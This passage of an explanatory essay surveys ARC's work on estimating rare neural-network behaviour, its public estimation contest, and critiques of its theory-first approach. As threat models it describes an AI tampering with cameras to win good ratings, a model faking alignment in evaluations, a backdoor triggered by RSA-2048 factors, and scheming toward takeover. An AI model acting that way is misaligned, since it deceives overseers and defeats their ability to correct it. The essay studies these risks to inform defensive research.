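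The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. The next network has four hidden neurons, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5% on lists of three numbers. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

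The third network has 16 hidden neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3% on lists of ten. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Some of them track the largest number seen so far with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate. But ARC could not untangle the dense connections of most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network, and it had no way to account for the errors in its approximations, so it could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the accuracy.

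The random networks in ARC's tests had about 330,000 weights, so size alone does not explain the failure. Those weights had no learned structure, but training had shaped the 432 parameters in ways that ARC's methods could not yet describe.

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. It suggested averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, to rule out a lucky guess. ARC said it would consider success on most of the larger models in the collection a major research breakthrough. When it announced its contest that May, it still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models".

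### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC returned to random networks for its contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC asked for improvements to its own algorithms, which break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest with ARC, gave each entry the weights of a set of random MLPs. The entry had to estimate every neuron's average value over Gaussian inputs, but the ranking used only the last layer. The score was the mean squared error, measured against a very large sampling run, multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used. Lower scores were better, and the fraction had a minimum value so that an inaccurate method could not win by using little computation. Because the budget counted arithmetic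 operations, slow running times did not disadvantage ARC's kind of method much.

The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced 32 layers for Phase 1 and a total prize pool of more than $150,000. The extra depth hurt the mechanistic methods. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

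One participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. According to the original version of the census, one team found that ARC's third-order cumulant method had a 46-fold advantage at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold advantage at depth 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated means accumulated from layer to layer.

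The leading published entries mostly ran the network on chosen inputs. Several used the same set of 66,048 directions, spread evenly to represent the Gaussian distribution better than random draws do. This approach still generalises from runs of the network, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

Team Puffi submitted entries of both kinds, which it describes in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. Its mechanistic entry, an improved form of cumulant propagation, scored about 1.65 × 10^-6. By jamesrahenry's figures, the team's best entry based on chosen inputs scored about 9.1 × 10^-8, 18 times better, and plain sampling would have scored about 6.5 × 10^-7. But the better entry also used a mechanistic method, tracking cumulants through the first nine layers to correct the result from the chosen inputs, which reduced the error by about 18%. Several other teams also found that mechanistic estimates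 worked better as an aid to sampling than as a replacement for it.

These scores come from the public leaderboard, but the prizes depended on a rerun with unseen networks. The organisers removed two implausibly good entries from the top of the board. The entry that then took first place scored about 1.8 × 10^-8, well ahead of every published method. As of jamesrahenry's August update to the census, its author had not explained how it worked.

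For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, with the stated aim of making methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest this would help. A simple mechanistic method performed about as well as plain sampling at the Phase 1 size, but at a width of 1,024 it stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48 layers. A mechanistic win in Phase 2 would fit ARC's theory about wide networks, but it would not overturn the result on deep, narrow ones.

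An early Phase 2 entry again combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a weighted average that gives 0.75 to a mechanistic estimate and 0.25 to a sampled one. The entry scored about 25% better than its baseline. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November.

ARC also offered prizes for the best algorithmic ideas. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so only the prizes for the best scores test whether mechanistic methods are more accurate.

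## Should theory of this kind be mixed with experiments?

Nobody in this debate argues for theory alone. Christiano, who has made the fullest case for starting with theory, expected in 2021 that practical work would eventually take far more effort than theory. People disagree about whether theory or experiments should lead, how much an experiment on today's models can show about a theory meant for future ones, and whether simple tools might be worth more than the theory that inspired them.

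### The case for starting with theory

Most alignment techniques depend on how neural networks happen to learn and generalise, and nobody knows how systems much more capable than today's will do so. In *My research methodology*, Christiano therefore reasons from the worst case. He put the chance of finding a method that works even then at only 25–50%, but he saw two advantages in the approach. Bad methods can be rejected quickly on paper, and methods can be checked against simple, extreme cases, because a method that should always work has to work there too.

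One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. If it understands the world better than the raters do, it could pick a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the videos look excellent whatever happens. Christiano didn't know whether a real system would do this, but he rejected the method because the possibility was consistent with everything he knew. An experiment on a weak model would probably have found no tampering, because the model wouldn't have been capable of it.

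ARC's current plans contain a similar argument. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be obfuscated, which means rewriting it so that the code reveals nothing beyond the program's outputs. Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, wrote in 2026 that if a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, no analysis of the finished network would work. ARC therefore plans to follow a network through training and record structure as it forms. Tests on ordinary networks would not have shown the need for this precaution unless training happened to obfuscate one of them.

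In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano gave a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He fears that they could all fail together. For example, a model with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would try to look aligned in every evaluation, so good results wouldn't show that it was aligned. If the methods do fail, developers might gain months or years by slowing down, but Christiano expects that period to be chaotic, with too little human attention available, so he wants somebody to do the slow thinking beforehand.

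He also gave one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He thinks a technical person should by default try to reduce that risk. He now believes that the large majority of alignment research should build scientific understanding, with a small share for fundamentally new methods. He describes ARC's approach as a backup plan.

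ARC's work has become easier to test since 2021. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist who spent two weeks there recalled having trouble translating ARC's earlier ideas into experiments on real models. During the visit, researchers still spent most of their working day arguing at a whiteboard, but they were discussing concrete combinatorics problems and could try the overall approach on small examples.

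### Vaintrob's case for testing the assumptions

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in 2024. When ARC published a map of its research that October, he objected that everything on it depended on heuristic explanations and that no results justified giving them such a central role. He compared ARC's approach to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base a theory of all physics on cellular automata, which are simple programs that update a grid of cells. Cellular automata may well be interesting without being the foundation of physics.

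Vaintrob wanted evidence about which independence assumptions hold in practice. A network that recognises cats has to respond to the texture of fur, which is recognisable even though its details are random. An explanation of the network would have to treat some parts of that texture as independent of others. ARC had no guess about which parts, and Vaintrob thought a healthy research programme should have some ideas at that level of detail. He also pointed out that surprise accounting, ARC's way of scoring explanations, helps only once there is an explanation to score.

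Vaintrob's deeper objection was to worst-case reasoning. Theorists who want a method to work for every possible model tend to avoid assumptions, because training might produce a model that breaks them. He replied that some assumptions, such as a quantity being exactly zero, are fragile, but others still hold after small changes to a system. Physicists such as Lev Landau made progress with these more robust assumptions. They noticed that certain physical systems shared simple large-scale behaviour, and worked out which large class of systems behaved this way. Vaintrob expected that theorists who stayed close to realistic networks would likewise find better mathematics than those who assumed nothing. This is a good reason to study real networks, but Christiano's worry remains, since a deceptive model might lie well outside the class that researchers had studied.

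Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and he conceded a good deal. He was comfortable defending the general claim that explanations should be mathematical rather than stories people tell about what parts of a network do. He considered independence assumptions a reasonable best guess but did not want ARC to be committed to them, and he thought ARC had spent too long on narrower formal criteria. He proposed looking for concrete cases that would either convince others or make ARC abandon its intuitions. He thought empirical approaches were more promising overall, but he argued for theory because far more people were already working on empirical approaches, and those approaches could all depend on the same facts about current models.

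Hilton and Vaintrob still wanted different things from experiments, because Hilton kept to ARC's view that experiments should develop its ideas, not test empirical assumptions. They also disagreed about what counts as progress. Hilton criticized mechanistic interpretability for seldom beating simpler methods at useful tasks. Vaintrob thought this standard was too demanding for a young science, because it would have given Darwin no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. He preferred to ask whether researchers had made principled predictions that could turn out to be false.

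ARC's 2024 experiment found that a poor independence assumption limited ARC's own method. By Vaintrob's standard, this finding was more useful than the ranking of methods, and it would have been worth knowing even if ARC's method had ranked first.

In early 2025, Vaintrob withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought ARC was trying to merge logical proof and statistical modelling, which he saw as unrelated. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see a connection through ARC's "no-coincidence principle", the conjecture that surprising behaviour always has a structural reason.

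Suppose a circuit has ten input bits and five output bits, and never outputs 00000. A function chosen at random has about a 1 in 130 trillion chance of having this property. The circuit might have it for a logical reason, such as its last output bit being fixed at 1. The reason might also be partly statistical. If the last bit depends on only three of the inputs, there is a 1 in 256 chance that it equals 1 on all eight combinations of those inputs. A full account of why circuits have the property would need both kinds of reason, and Vaintrob came to see the search for such accounts as a real and interesting problem.

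He still thought that ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and that its most general claims would run into problems with unprovable statements and cryptography. He advised ARC to study particular systems and do more experiments.

ARC's move later that year towards beating random sampling partly answered this criticism. Eric Neyman of ARC wrote that most of its progress in 2025 came from that change, and that progress was the fastest Neyman had seen since first interning there in 2022. But ARC's clearest success since then doesn't answer Vaintrob's question about fur, because it was on random networks, which have not learned to recognise anything.

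### Matolcsi's case for simpler tools

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that low probability estimation in its full form is possible. He asks how anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes a response of at least a hundred words that ends in "I want to kill you". A response could arrive at that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways. If the model can also search the web, the chance depends on what it finds.

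Another of his examples concerns events that are linked in the world but not in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10^-12, but they probably aren't independent. If a tenth of the prompts with one property had all three, the probability would be 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times higher, and the sample could easily contain no such prompt. Studying the model would not reveal the link unless the model had learned it.

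ARC replied that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model "knows". For instance, a model that is waiting for a signal to seize power must have some expectation of when the signal will come. Matolcsi thought this reasonable, but pointed out that a model usually doesn't know how often it will misbehave by accident, so the method would be little help with ordinary failures. After a year at ARC, he still could not explain what "knows" meant here. He thought that extracting the scheming model's expectation was just the old problem of getting a model to report its beliefs.

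Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate, regardless of whether the estimate is accurate. They would need a distribution of inputs that gives the dangerous ones a reasonable probability. Matolcsi's counterexample, which he credits to Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but developers can't deliberately include them in the distribution without first finding them. Random guesses would contain the factors with so little probability that training would barely change how the model behaves when it receives them. ARC acknowledged the problem and hoped that a more sophisticated method would solve it, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

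ARC has since changed its answer on real-world data. In 2025, one of its researchers conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the issue. Winer now proposes to learn about the world from samples and about the model from its structure. Sampling the world's data is safe because nothing has shaped it to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Researchers can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the function's average output. If the function squares its input, and the inputs have a true mean and variance of 1, this method has about a third less squared error than averaging the function over the same samples. But real prompts are much harder to describe than a bell curve, and Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

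Christiano answered a related objection after he returned. ARC had been prepared to let explanations take some facts as given, even facts about a closed system, such as that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. Matolcsi had asked what would limit this, since an explanation that also took it as given that the model behaves well when asked to would miss deception entirely. Christiano now says that ARC must explain everything in a purely computational system and may take only facts about outside data as given. An explanation of a chess program should predict how much losing its queen hurts the program's chances against a given opponent, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. This makes ARC's goal even more ambitious, and ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling a behaviour inside such a system inexplicable.

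Matolcsi saw more immediate promise in training against rough estimates from much simpler tools, even if the numbers can't be trusted as probabilities. He also thought ARC's work might produce a useful technique, much as interpretability research produced sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable parts. Researchers have since made sampling rare chatbot responses much more efficient without any general theory of explanation, which partly supports his view, though their methods still can't detect failures that no search can find.

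### The same choice in interpretability

Two large interpretability teams have also moved towards practical work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team now measures its progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team used to focus on understanding networks fully and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

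Lindsey argues largely from urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so developers may catch less by reading what it writes. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which its models have already misbehaved. These are good reasons for a company to work on monitoring now, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible.

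Christiano thinks ambitious interpretability is very close to ARC's agenda. He considers both extremely hard and says he understands why people choose something more pragmatic. Two well-resourced teams have retreated from a similar goal, which should lower confidence that ARC will reach its own. But their retreat also strengthens Hilton's argument for a varied portfolio, because fewer people are now working on what might be needed if the practical methods fail.

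### What would count as failure?

The case for experiments is clearest in practical work, where they quickly reveal failures, such as a monitor missing bad behaviour that testers planted or an estimator needing more computation than sampling. Success is harder to interpret, because a tool can pass every test on models that hide nothing and then fail on a model that hides something.

Christiano's 2021 method made it easy to reject a particular proposal but much harder to say when the whole programme had failed. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how convincing a failure story had to be, Christiano replied that he treated a story as plausible until somebody showed that it wasn't. In *My research methodology*, he counted it as a victory either to find a method with no plausible failure story or to explain why no such method can exist. The programme would fail only if it did neither,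 and he gave no date for judging that.

Experiments help most with this problem when theorists commit beforehand to what a bad result would mean. ARC's 2024 experiment was weak in this respect, because ARC could reasonably blame a loss on the method's lack of any real explanation. The AlgZoo networks are a better test, because ARC says its methods should eventually match sampling on them.

In his 2026 overview, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. He evidently didn't count ARC's handmade explanations of its smallest trained networks as full understanding. He wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks and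 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He also said that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training.

A contestant from ARC's public challenge replied that a private tool had already derived the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. According to the contestant's AI-written summary, the result matched a sampled figure to six decimal places with nothing left over. The match is suspiciously close, since a sampled figure contains random error that the true accuracy does not. Sorting the errors in a sample into categories would produce this kind of match but would not be a mechanistic estimate.

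Christiano gives a 10% chance to the ambitious goals of finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Someone who accepts those figures could support the project while expecting it to fail, so failure alone would not show that starting with theory had been a mistake.

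The more important question would be which of ARC's assumptions had failed. If ARC never explains the AlgZoo networks, that will count against its assumption that explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. It will be only weak evidence about whether explanations exist, because a search can fail even if they do. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months of his August 2026 post, between February and August 2027. He did not specify what result would settle whether it had failed.
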